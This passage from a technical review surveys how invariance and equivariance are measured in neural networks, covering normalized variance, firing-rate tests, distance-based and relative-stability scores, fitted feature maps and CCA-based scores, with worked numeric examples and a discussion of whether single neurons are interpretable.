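The alternative that Quiroga and colleagues propose has no threshold. They first published it in 2019, in *Measuring (in)variances in CNNs*, and now call it normalized variance. For each unit, one fills in a table with a row for every image and a column for every transformation, including the one that does nothing. Each entry is the unit's activation for that image under that transformation. The score is

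normalized variance = (average variance within a row) / (average variance within a column).

The numerator measures how much the unit's response changes when one image undergoes different transformations. The denominator measures how much the response differs between images under the same transformation. Low values indicate invariance, whereas high values indicate it in the firing-rate score.

For example, take two images under two rotations:

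| | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Image B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Variance | 32 | 8 | |

The row variances average 2 and the column variances average 20, so the score is 2/20 = 0.1. These are sample variances, computed by dividing by one less than the number of values. Dividing by the number of values instead gives 1/10, the same ratio here.

A score of 0 means exact invariance to the transformations in the table. At 1, transforming an image changes the unit's response as much as replacing it with another image does, and above 1, transforming it changes the response more. Quiroga and colleagues stress that the score is only relative, and it depends on which images are in the table. If image B had produced 7 and 9 instead of 1 and 3, each row would still have a variance of 2, but so would each column, and the score would be 1. A varied set of images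 therefore makes a unit look more invariant than a uniform set does, even if rotation changes its response by the same amount.

The researchers also allow standard deviations in place of variances, for numerical stability, and say that the interpretation does not change. Scores of 0 and 1 mean the same thing in both versions, but intermediate scores differ. The example above would score 0.33 instead of 0.1, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

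A constant unit has no variance in either direction, so its score would be 0/0. Quiroga and colleagues set the score to 1 so that the unit does not count as invariant. If only the denominator is zero, they set the score to infinity. This can happen near the edges of an image. For example, if every image in a collection has a centered object on a black background, a unit that responds to the corner gives the same value for all of them until a shift moves part of an object into the corner.

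They also tried a standard statistical test, the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the column averages differ by more than chance would explain. It classified almost every unit as not invariant, so it could not distinguish between networks. It can also wrongly classify a unit as invariant. In the example, both columns average 5, so the test would detect no effect of rotation, although rotation changed the unit's response to both images.

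### Channels and distances

In a convolutional layer, one filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. Quiroga and colleagues give each map a single score by averaging the numerators and the denominators separately over all positions, then dividing. Averaging the ratios instead would let a few positions dominate. Suppose a position in the center has a numerator variance of 1 and a denominator variance of 10, a ratio of 0.1, and one in a corner has variances of 0.1 and 0.01, a ratio of 10. The average ratio is about 5, but averaging the variances before dividing gives 0.11, which better reflects the center, where the activations vary most.

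This score compares activations only at the same position across inputs. If the object moves and the filter's response moves with it, the activation at every position along the way changes, so the channel counts as not invariant.

Variance measures spread around a single average, so it poorly describes a unit whose activations form two clusters, for example high for some classes and near zero for the others. A second version of the score therefore replaces the variance of a row or column with the average distance between all pairs of its entries. If the distance is the squared difference, the result is essentially the normalized variance again. With absolute differences, the example gives 1/3. This version can also compare entire feature maps, using any distance between images.

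The distance version needs more computation and memory because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. Quiroga and colleagues reduce both by comparing only inputs in the same batch, but 10 million activations in batches of 512 still take about 20 gigabytes of memory.

The paper lists a class-conditional version among its contributions but does not give a formula. The obvious form would fill the table with images of a single class, such as dogs. The score would then compare the effect of rotation with the differences between dogs. If a unit responded equally to all dogs, its score would have a small denominator and could be poor, even though a dog classifier needs such a unit.

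### How the two scores compare

Quiroga and colleagues tested both scores on a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, using sets of 25 rotations, 25 changes of scale and 25 shifts. Stronger augmentation should produce more invariance, so they checked whether a score detects invariance by training several copies of the network, some without augmentation and others with increasingly strong augmentation, and measuring all of them under the strongest transformations.

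The normalized variance followed this pattern. Most of the change was in the fully connected layers near the output, with occasional smaller changes in the last convolutional layers. The firing-rate score did not follow the pattern, and often showed less invariance in the networks trained with augmentation.

Quiroga and colleagues departed from the 2009 test by estimating each threshold instead of storing and sorting activations. Their estimate assumes that a unit's activations follow a normal distribution. They say that this leaves the interpretation unchanged, but one of their own results suggests that it matters. The firing-rate score differed between a convolutional layer and the ELU activation function right after it. An ELU is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of a unit's activations. With an exact percentile as the threshold, the unit would fire on the same inputs before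 and after the ELU, and the two scores would be equal. The difference must therefore come from the estimated thresholds.

Their formula also averages the local firing rate over the whole dataset, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used only inputs that drive the unit strongly. If the program followed the formula, the score would be close to 1 for any unit that fires about as often on rotated images as on upright ones, even if it fires on different images each time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that normalized variance responds to augmentation, but weak evidence against the original firing-rate test.

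Normalized variance can also be estimated from a small sample. With 24 images and 24 transformations, the value was within 10.6 percent of the one computed from 2,304 of each, and with 385 of each the error fell to 1.5 percent. The score also varies little when the same network is retrained. Quiroga and colleagues measured it during training and found that the pattern of invariance across the layers was mostly settled after one or two passes through the data.

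The firing-rate test examines a unit only around the inputs that activate it most strongly, while normalized variance uses every image. A unit that detects a rare feature, and responds weakly and erratically to everything else, may therefore score well on the firing-rate test but badly on normalized variance.

### Whether a unit is the right thing to score

Both methods assume that single units are worth measuring. But a unit's score depends on how its layer divides information among units, and the same information can be divided differently. For example, one layer might contain the units x1 and x2, and another x1 + x2 and x2 − x1. Apart from a scale factor, the second layer is the first with its axes rotated by 45 degrees. If the inputs are (1, 3) and (5, 9) and the transformation swaps the two numbers in each, both units in the first layer have a normalized variance of 0.38. In the second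 layer, the sum has a perfect score of 0, while the difference has a very poor score of 10.

If the next layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs, suitable weights make the two networks compute the same output, even though their unit scores would differ completely. A ReLU between the layers prevents this because it acts on each unit separately. This is a reason to expect that individual units might have some meaning of their own, but researchers dispute whether they do in practice.

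For several years the common view was that single neurons mostly do not represent single concepts. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, where the principal components of the activations (the weighted combinations of units that vary most) gave better explanations than the neurons did.

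If this view is right, a unit score may average over unrelated things. Suppose half of a neuron's strongest inputs are cats and half are cars, and it keeps firing on 90 percent of the rotated cats but only 10 percent of the rotated cars. Its firing-rate score is 50, which describes neither group. A layer might also have an invariance that no single unit has, like the sum in the example above. One remedy is to score features instead of neurons. Researchers often find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a layer as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Both scores can be applied to these features unchanged, but they then measure the autoencoder as well as the original network.

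Several publications in 2026 challenged the common view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of mixing, some of which Cammarata had worked on. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

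The cat and car neuron now has a simpler explanation. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata found that the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron keeps responding when a car replaces a cat, as long as the V remains, which is an invariance that nobody thought to test. The report also quotes skeptics, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture.

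If Cammarata is right, a unit score usually describes one identifiable thing, which makes it much more useful. But the two poles of a neuron can still have different functions. The firing-rate test uses only the sign that gives the better score, while normalized variance mixes the two. Scoring each pole separately would avoid both problems. The score also depends on the threshold. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general. Replacing the Titanic with another ship would stop this neuron firing if the threshold were high, but might not if it were low.

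*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for a high threshold. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each pass of a newer Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The 1 percent threshold of 2009 lies within that upper range, so the idea of firing may suit modern networks better than Quiroga and colleagues thought, at least in language models. The study also found that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

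*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what they contribute to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. This neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

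The finding does not rule out that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs at different times. The "John" neuron might keep firing when someone rewords a question about the Gospel but stop when someone rewords one about the software. A single average would hide this difference, so it is better to group a unit's strongest inputs and report a score for each group. Both scores measure only when a unit responds, so they cannot show whether a change in the response affects anything later in the network.

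The case for neurons is not settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open language models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No one had yet independently tested the Cammarata estimate of 90 percent, but inneratom-ai planned to.

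The global firing rate is harder to define in mixture-of-experts language models, where a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. The same study found that neurons in two such models looked unusually selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. A unit's firing rate on the tokens that reach it can therefore differ greatly from its rate on all tokens, and the firing-rate score depends on which rate is used. Rewording a sentence may also send a token to a different expert, in which case the original unit does not run at all.

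## Scoring whole layers by distance

The simplest way to score a whole layer is to transform an input and measure how far the layer's representation moves. Unlike unit scores, the ratios between such distances are the same whether a layer's units hold x1 and x2 or their sum and difference. With the units x1 and x2, swapping the two numbers in the inputs (1, 3) and (5, 9) moves the representation by 4.2 on average, and the representations of the two inputs are 7.2 apart, which gives a ratio of 0.59. With x1 + x2 and x2 − x1, both distances are √2 times as large, so the ratio doesn't change.

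### Why a distance needs a yardstick

Suppose rotating a picture moves its representation by 2. If the representations of different pictures are typically 10 apart, this is a small move, and dividing 2 by 10 gives a score of 0.2. If they are typically only 2 apart, the score is 1, which means that rotating a picture changes the representation about as much as replacing it with a different picture.

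The raw distance can also change when the network's behavior does not. Halving all the features and doubling the weights that the next layer applies to them leaves the output unchanged, but rotation now moves the representation by 1 instead of 2, which would suggest twice as much invariance. Kvinge and colleagues therefore divide the raw distance by the average distance between different inputs. Here that average also halves, from 10 to 5, so the ratio stays at 0.2.

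Dividing by a single number corrects only for a change of scale that affects all features equally. Suppose a layer has two units, different pictures differ by 10 in the first unit, and rotation changes only the second, by 1. The score is 0.1. Multiplying the second unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the score to 1. This holds even with a ReLU between the layers, because multiplying by a positive number before or after a ReLU gives the same result.

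In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made changes of this kind to trained networks by applying an invertible linear map to the last hidden layer and its inverse to the classifier's weights. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the representations of pairs of images changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbors. Cain recommends using measures that do not depend on the coordinates, or choosing the coordinates explicitly. One choice is whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions. However, whitening gives directions that the network barely uses as much weight as the important ones.

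### Distance from the mean of the orbit

Kvinge and colleagues call their score the empirical equivariance deviation. To measure invariance, it compares each response with the mean response over the orbit:

deviation = (1/M) · average over x and t of m(f(t(x)), f̄(x)).

Here f̄(x) is the mean of f over all transformed versions of x, m is a distance, and M, the yardstick, is the average of m over pairs of different inputs. The deviation is zero for a perfectly invariant network if m is Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

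Measuring from the mean gives smaller numbers than measuring from the original. If an orbit has two versions whose representations are 2 apart, each is 1 from their mean. With a yardstick of 10, the deviation is 0.1 measured from the mean and 0.2 measured from the original.

The score has three main forms:

| Form | What it compares | Distance m | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | Features that enter the classifier | Euclidean distance or negative cosine similarity | Average over pairs of different inputs |
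| Softmax | Class probabilities | KL divergence | None |
| Channelwise | Channels of a convolutional layer | Negative cosine similarity | None |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The minus sign makes higher values always mean less invariance. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The channelwise form tests for equivariance, so it rotates each channel of the original image's representation before comparing it with the same channel for the rotated image.

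### Where augmented networks become invariant

In their main experiment, Kvinge and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by the eight multiples of 45 degrees. A circular mask removed the corners of each image so they could not affect the result. Each score used 50 random test images, since more made little difference, and the yardstick used 200. The researchers scored their ten ordinary and ten rotation-equivariant digit networks. Each network had six convolutional blocks and had trained on randomly rotated digits.

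The latent and softmax deviations of the ordinary networks fell during training, so these networks were becoming more invariant to rotation. But their convolutional layers did not become more equivariant, apart from a small change early on. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the invariance arose in the final layers, rather than through a series of equivariant layers followed by pooling, which is how designers build it into equivariant networks.

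The channelwise score could have missed equivariance that involves more than one channel. For example, if one channel detects horizontal edges and another detects vertical ones, a quarter turn moves the response from one to the other. The researchers checked AlexNet for this by looking for filters that were rotated copies of each other. An equivariant version of the network had exact copies, but the ordinary versions did not, and training with rotated images did not clearly bring their filters closer to being copies. The researchers describe this check as preliminary.

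*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) looked for such pairs by comparing each channel with rotated versions of all the channels in its layer and keeping the best match. In the early and middle layers of a seven-layer network, equivariance was much higher than invariance. The paper attributes this gap to channels that hold rotated versions of the same feature. But each layer had 20 channels, and the best of 20 matches will be fairly good even if no channel has learned a rotated copy of another.

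In both studies, training on rotated images had its effect in the late layers. Bruintjes and colleagues trained the same network on upright digits and on digits turned by random quarter turns, and found no significant difference in equivariance until the late layers. But when they trained a ResNet on randomly cropped CIFAR-10 photographs, its invariance to shifts increased from the middle layers onward.

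### New data and untrained networks

An invariance learned from digits might not extend to other images. Kvinge and colleagues tested their digit networks on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, on characters from other scripts, and on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They computed the yardstick from each new dataset because they had in mind an engineer who applies a fixed, trained network to a new task.

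On these images, the features of the ordinary trained networks were slightly less invariant than those of the equivariant networks, but much more invariant than those of untrained networks. Some of the rotation invariance the ordinary networks learned from augmentation therefore carried over to other images. The researchers call the effect mild and suggest using an equivariant architecture when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

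The untrained networks still looked the most invariant at the output, where the score doesn't account for how much the output varies between different pictures. A network that barely responds to any input can therefore look invariant. For example, if a two-class network gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 for an upright picture and 0.49 and 0.51 for the rotated one, its softmax deviation is only 0.0002, although its predicted class changes. A network that gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the upright picture and 0.5 and 0.5 for the rotated one has a deviation of 0.10. Dividing by the average divergence between different pictures would reveal the first network's lack of response, because that average would also be tiny.

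### Pretraining and self-supervision

Kvinge and colleagues also trained four image network architectures to classify ships in overhead photographs, where no orientation is special. They trained each one five times from random weights and five times from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The networks that started from random weights had more invariant features, as measured by Euclidean distance. Training made their features slightly less invariant and made those of the pretrained networks slightly more invariant. A plausible reason is that ImageNet contains few upside-down dogs or vehicles, so the pretrained networks still had to learn to ignore orientation. The pretrained networks were nevertheless slightly more accurate. The softmax scores showed no clear pattern.

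A last experiment used mirror images of ImageNet photographs and four published networks from the ResNet family. Two were trained with labels and two, DINO and SimCLR, without them. SimCLR was clearly the most invariant by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, as expected, since its training rewards similar representations for altered copies of an image, including mirrored ones. The training also pushes different images apart, which increases the yardstick and may account for some of SimCLR's advantage. DINO's rank relative to the two networks trained with labels depended on which of the two measures was used. Training without labels therefore does not seem to produce invariance by itself, although one network of each kind is limited evidence.

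### Euclidean distance and cosine similarity

The two distances also gave opposite results for the digit networks. The equivariant networks' features were more invariant than those of the ordinary networks by Euclidean distance, but less invariant by cosine similarity. Kvinge and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, whereas the equivariant architecture constrains length as well as direction. The other is that the yardstick caused the reversal, since without it the equivariant networks' features were more invariant by cosine similarity too.

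For example, suppose that an equivariant network's rotated copies of a digit have a similarity of 0.95 to their mean, and different digits have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. In an ordinary network, the figures are 0.9 and 0.3. The deviations are −0.95/0.5 = −1.9 and −0.9/0.3 = −3, so the ordinary network counts as more invariant, even though it keeps the rotated copies less close together, because it separates different digits better. Which network is preferable depends on the use. For finding similar pictures, separation matters as much as closeness. The division also makes the score unstable, because if different inputs have nearly perpendicular representations, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes very large in magnitude.

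Another weakness of cosine similarity, demonstrated by Bruintjes and colleagues, is that it rises when all activations rise by the same amount. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 1 to every entry gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose similarity is 0.8. Average activations differ between layers, so a layer can look more equivariant just because its activations are higher. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, equivariance scores based on cosine similarity correlated at 0.63 with the layers' average activations. Using Pearson correlation instead, which subtracts each vector's average first, reduced this to 0.11. The channelwise score of Kvinge and colleagues uses cosine similarity without a baseline, so its comparisons between layers, including the finding that equivariance decays with depth, need some caution.

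### Stability to smooth warps

A smooth warp, which mathematicians call a diffeomorphism, stretches and bends a picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber. It rarely affects what the picture shows, so one might expect good image networks to ignore it.

In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) measured how far random warps moved each layer's representation, divided by the median distance between the representations of random images. Before training, networks with pooling layers were more stable than those without. After training, both kinds were nearly equally stable at every depth, and the networks with pooling were less stable than before. Classification seems to need a certain amount of stability rather than as much as possible.

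Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, used a different yardstick, the response to random noise:

R = average of ‖f(τ(x)) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Here τ is a random warp and η is noise that changes the pixels by as much as the warp typically does. At R = 1, the network is as sensitive to warps as to noise. Because the formula squares the distances, R = 0.01 means that a warp moves the output about a tenth as far as the noise does. The averages can be means or medians, and the main results use medians.

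The researchers built each warp from sine waves of random strength that vanish at the edges, so the image's border stays in place. They chose warps that move points by about one pixel. With much smaller warps, R depended on the interpolation method, so it partly measured the image processing instead of the network.

Untrained networks had an R close to 1. Training reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks, on all four image collections tested. Simple networks did not improve in this way. In a fully connected network, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous one, R rose above 1 during training. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between R and test error was 0.97, computed on logarithms. The fitted curve was

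test error ≈ 0.2 · √R,

which gives an error of about 2 percent for R = 0.01 and 6 percent for R = 0.1.

### What relative stability measures

A network can have a low R and still be sensitive to warps, because R also depends on the network's response to noise. Petrini and colleagues write R as D/G, where D is the response to warps and G the response to noise, each divided by the squared distance between different images. D is therefore a whole-layer counterpart of normalized variance. If D and G are both 0.04, R is 1. If training leaves D at 0.04 and raises G to 0.4, R falls to 0.1, although warps still move the output as far as before relative to the distance between images.

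When the researchers trained networks on more data, G always rose, while D rose in some cases and fell in others. Test error was much more closely related to their ratio, R, than to D or G alone. The researchers suggest that an accurate classifier has to change its output sharply near the boundary between two classes, which makes it sensitive to noise. They also suggest that a network that treats warped images alike can learn where to place such boundaries from fewer examples. R therefore predicts accuracy better than D does, but D is the better measure of invariance to warps.

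To study how the stability arises, the same group later randomly rewired the connections between channels in trained networks without changing the filters (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022, *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*). R still fell from layer to layer, but less than before. Because rewiring preserves averaging over neighboring positions but disrupts the way channels are combined, this result shows that the networks had learned to pool in both ways.

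The group also explained why noise sensitivity grows. They analyzed a simple task in which each image contains two bright pixels and the label depends on the distance between them. Let A be the width over which a single bright pixel has spread by a given layer. In networks that compute an output at every position, averaging over neighbors gives

D ∝ 1/A² and G ∝ A, so R ∝ 1/A³.

When A doubles, D falls to a quarter, G doubles and R falls to an eighth. D falls because averaging blurs the exact position of the pixels. The noise adds up instead of cancelling, because ReLU has already removed its negative part and left only the positive part.

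This account does not explain why stability correlates with accuracy. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) studies that question with artificial data, in which each class consists of large features made of smaller ones. Several patterns of small features, called synonyms, can stand for the same large feature. Blank spaces between the features let them move slightly without changing the class. For each layer, Tomasini and Wyart measured how much the response changed when they moved features and when they swapped synonyms, and divided both changes by the distance between the layer's responses to different inputs.

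Networks became insensitive to both changes at about the same training-set size at which they learned the task. All the synonyms and shifted versions of a feature have the same statistical relation to the label, so a network with enough examples to detect that relation can group them together. Stability and accuracy may therefore be correlated because both depend on learning the features, and making a network more stable by other means need not make it more accurate. Tomasini and Wyart could not test the prediction about synonyms on ordinary photographs because they had no way to swap the parts of a picture. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports the same invariance to synonyms inside a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise.

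Learning features does not always help. In fully connected networks trained on images, *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) found that R was consistently lower when training hardly changed the features than when the networks learned new ones. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) concludes that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore fixed directions in the input, such as irrelevant pixels, but can do poorly with rotations and smooth warps.

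### Transformations that do not fit

Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that their score requires a known group of transformations. This excludes changes of background, which have no known group, and changes of scale, which they class as a semigroup, a family whose members need not have inverses. Measuring equivariance inside the network also requires knowing how the features should change, which nobody knows for a change of color. Some newer scores, such as *SEIS* (2026), don't require this knowledge.

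Relative stability compares each warped picture with the original rather than with the mean of an orbit, so the transformations don't have to form a group. But it needs a way to generate the transformation and random noise of the same size. Both are easy to produce for pixels, but adding a small amount of noise to a sentence has no obvious meaning.

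## Telling lost information from re-encoded information

The distance a representation moves doesn't show whether information was lost. When an image rotates, the same information may end up in other units of the layer, where later layers can still use it, or some of it may be lost. Suppose one layer holds both numbers of an input (x1, x2) and a narrower layer holds only x1. Swapping the numbers in (1, 3) moves the wide layer's representation by 2.8, from (1, 3) to (3, 1), and the narrow layer's by 2, from 1 to 3. The narrow layer looks slightly more invariant, but its new value can't be predicted from its old one, whereas the wide layer's new values are just its old ones reordered.

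The distinction depends on whether a rule t' exists such that f(t(x)) = t'(f(x)), as equivariance requires. Researchers do not know t' in advance for a network's internal representations, but they can estimate it, look for signs of it in the main directions of the activations, or test only whether f(x) and f(t(x)) determine each other.

### Fitting a map

Lenc and Vedaldi estimate t' from examples. They compute a layer's features for many images and for their transformed copies, and fit a matrix A and a vector b such that

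f(t(x)) ≈ A · f(x) + b.

If A is close to the identity matrix and b is close to zero, the layer is invariant. If some other A predicts the new features well, the layer has re-encoded the information.

The main difficulty is the size of A, which has an entry for every pair of features. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on the hand-designed description that counts edge directions. A small patch needed about a million coefficients, but they had only 1,000 training images, so ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Letting each new feature depend on only five old ones worked much better. For a 180-degree rotation, the exact map only reorders the counts. The restricted fit had no error in this case, while the unrestricted fits did not find the map.

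Lenc and Vedaldi then fitted maps to the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. Each map moves every activation to the position where the transformation takes it, then applies small filters that mix the channels. They trained these filters to make the rest of the network classify correctly, rather than to reproduce the features. To test a map, they gave the network transformed images, used the map at one layer to undo the change, and measured the classification error. The table gives this error on ImageNet and the share of channels they counted as invariant, both in percent. The error was 43 percent on unaltered images.

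| Layer with the map | Mirror image: error | Mirror image: invariant channels | Quarter turn: error | Quarter turn: invariant channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | – | 75 | – |
| 1 | 43 | 54 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 45 | 51 | 46 | 11 |
| 3 | 45 | 62 | 47 | 31 |
| 4 | 44 | 89 | 49 | 26 |
| 5 | 44 | 99.6 | 53 | 22 |

Rotating the images by 90 degrees raised the error from 43 to 75 percent, but a linear map at the first layer removed almost all of the increase. That layer had therefore kept nearly everything the classifier needed, in a form the map could recover. At the fifth layer, the best map still left an error of 53 percent. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers hold more specialized information, so a perfect map may not exist for changes that were absent from the training data.

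Because the filters learn from class labels, they could lower the error by improving the classifier instead of undoing the rotation. The results for mirror images suggest that this effect was small, since the network already handled those images well and the extra filters brought hardly any gain. Still, from the third layer on, maps trained to reproduce the features came closer to the true features than maps trained on class labels, but gave much worse classifications.

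To count invariant channels, the researchers replaced as many of the filters as they could with ones that leave a channel unmixed, until classification became more than 5 percent worse. A channel that passes this test doesn't have to be combined with other channels, but its activations may still have to move to new positions, so the test is weaker than the usual definition of invariance. For example, 98 percent of channels at the fifth layer counted as invariant to rescaling the image by a factor of √2, yet without a map the error on rescaled images was 61 percent.

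### When a map exists

A map can fit poorly because the information is missing or because the map is of the wrong kind. Suppose x1 is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and x2 is always the square of x1. After a swap, the narrow layer holds x2 instead of x1, and squaring the old value gives the new one exactly. But the best straight line through the three points is flat, so a linear fit finds no relation. The fit alone gives only the total squared error, which Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, splits into the error that would remain with the best possible map of any kind and the extra error from restricting the choice of maps.

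Sun also states when an exact map exists. The condition is that inputs with the same representation must still share one after the transformation:

if f(x) = f(y), then f(t(x)) = f(t(y)).

The narrow layer fails this test. It gives (1, 3) and (1, 5) the same value, 1, but after a swap it gives them 3 and 5, and no rule can map 1 to both. A layer that holds x1 + x2 also discards information, but it passes because a swap leaves the sum unchanged. A layer can discard information and still pass if any inputs that share a value before the transformation also share one after it. When this condition holds for every transformation in a family, the maps also combine correctly. For example, applying the map for a quarter turn twice gives the map for a half turn.

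For linear layers, Sun derives a formula for the quality of the best linear map. In small trained linear networks, this quality correlated strongly with how much discarded information the transformation made visible again (−0.97), and much less with how many dimensions the layer kept (0.50). But the formula assumes evenly spread inputs, and its predictions for real image networks were too high by 0.40 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

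The condition can be tested without fitting a map. Sun took pairs of images whose network outputs were closer than those of 99 percent of all pairs, made the same change to both images, and counted how many pairs stayed that close. Across four pretrained networks, 25 to 46 percent of pairs did so after a change of hue and 58 to 82 percent after blurring, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. An exact map would require all of them to stay that close. Figures far above chance are unsurprising because images with similar outputs often look alike to begin with, and blurring makes all images more alike.

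Sun's fitted maps became worse with depth, as they had in AlexNet. A score of 1 means editing the features has the same effect on the output as really changing the image, and 0 means the edit is no better than leaving the features alone. For hue in ResNet50, the best linear map's score fell from 0.60 at the shallowest of four depths to 0.10 at the deepest. Measuring the effect on the output was important because a purely geometric score ranked a random rotation of the features above every fitted map at 15 of the 42 places tested. By the output measure, the rotation did worse than no edit at every place.

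In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network is identifiable and exactly equivariant as a whole, its hidden layers must also be equivariant, apart from inactive or duplicate units. A network is identifiable, roughly, if any two settings of its weights that compute the same function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the units. Mathematicians have proved this property for networks with several smooth activation functions, including tanh, but it is an open problem for ReLU.

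### Comparing the main directions

*SEIS* avoids fitting a map from one set of features to the other, and gives separate scores for equivariance and invariance. The procedure has three steps:

1. Record a layer's activations for a batch of images and for their transformed copies. Arrange each set as a table with a row for every position in the feature map and a column for every combination of image and channel.
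2. Keep only the main directions of each table, enough to account for 99 percent of its variance.
3. Find pairs of weighted combinations of positions, one from each table, that correlate as strongly as possible. This is called canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

If ρ is the correlation of a pair, and w and v are its two sets of weights, the scores are

equivariance = average over pairs of ρ,

invariance = average over pairs of ρ · |cosine similarity of w and v|.

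Suppose rotating the images moves a response from the top left of the feature map to the top right. The top-left row of the original table then matches the top-right row of the new one, so ρ is 1. But the weights fall on different positions, so their cosine similarity is 0. This pair contributes 1 to the equivariance average and 0 to the invariance average.

To check the scores, the researchers took activations from one convolutional layer and shifted, scaled or rotated them directly, so they knew the true relation between the original and changed activations. Both scores were close to 1 for unchanged activations and close to 0 for random ones. After the geometric changes, equivariance stayed above 0.85 and invariance dropped sharply, as it should.

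They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees plus small shifts and changes of scale. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Training with the same kind of transformations raised equivariance in the deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41.

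Augmentation was able to raise both scores, even though a response cannot both move and stay put, because stronger correlations tend to raise both. The invariance score multiplies each correlation by a number no greater than 1, so it can never exceed the equivariance score. The two invariance scores without augmentation, 0.34 and 0.28, come from separate experiments. If the networks were otherwise trained alike, chance differences between runs could be almost half as large as the gain from augmentation. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it also appeared in larger ResNets and because Bruintjes and colleagues, using a different score, found that augmentation raised equivariance. In their experiments, convolutions and smaller model capacity also raised equivariance.

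The task also affects the scores. Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, need location information, so one would expect them to be more equivariant than classifiers. The researchers trained one network to classify, another to segment and a third to do both. At the last layer before the output branches, the classifier had the lowest scores and the combined network had the highest, at 0.54 for equivariance and 0.22 for invariance. They attribute the classifier's low scores to its final averaging over all positions, which removes any penalty for misplaced features.

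In a vision transformer, invariance never rose above about 0.06, while equivariance rose from 0.44 to 0.59 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.47. Removing the signals that mark each patch's position reduced the average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47. Because the signals were removed after training, part of the drop may reflect general damage to the network.

A layer can have a low equivariance score without having lost information. The method detects only linear relations between positions, and it compares each channel with the same channel in the transformed copy. If rotation moves a response from one channel to another, the columns no longer correspond and the score falls. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed this weakness on features whose channels mix under rotation. The score's decline with depth in ResNet-18 could therefore reflect lost information, mixing between channels, or both.

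### Whether each representation determines the other

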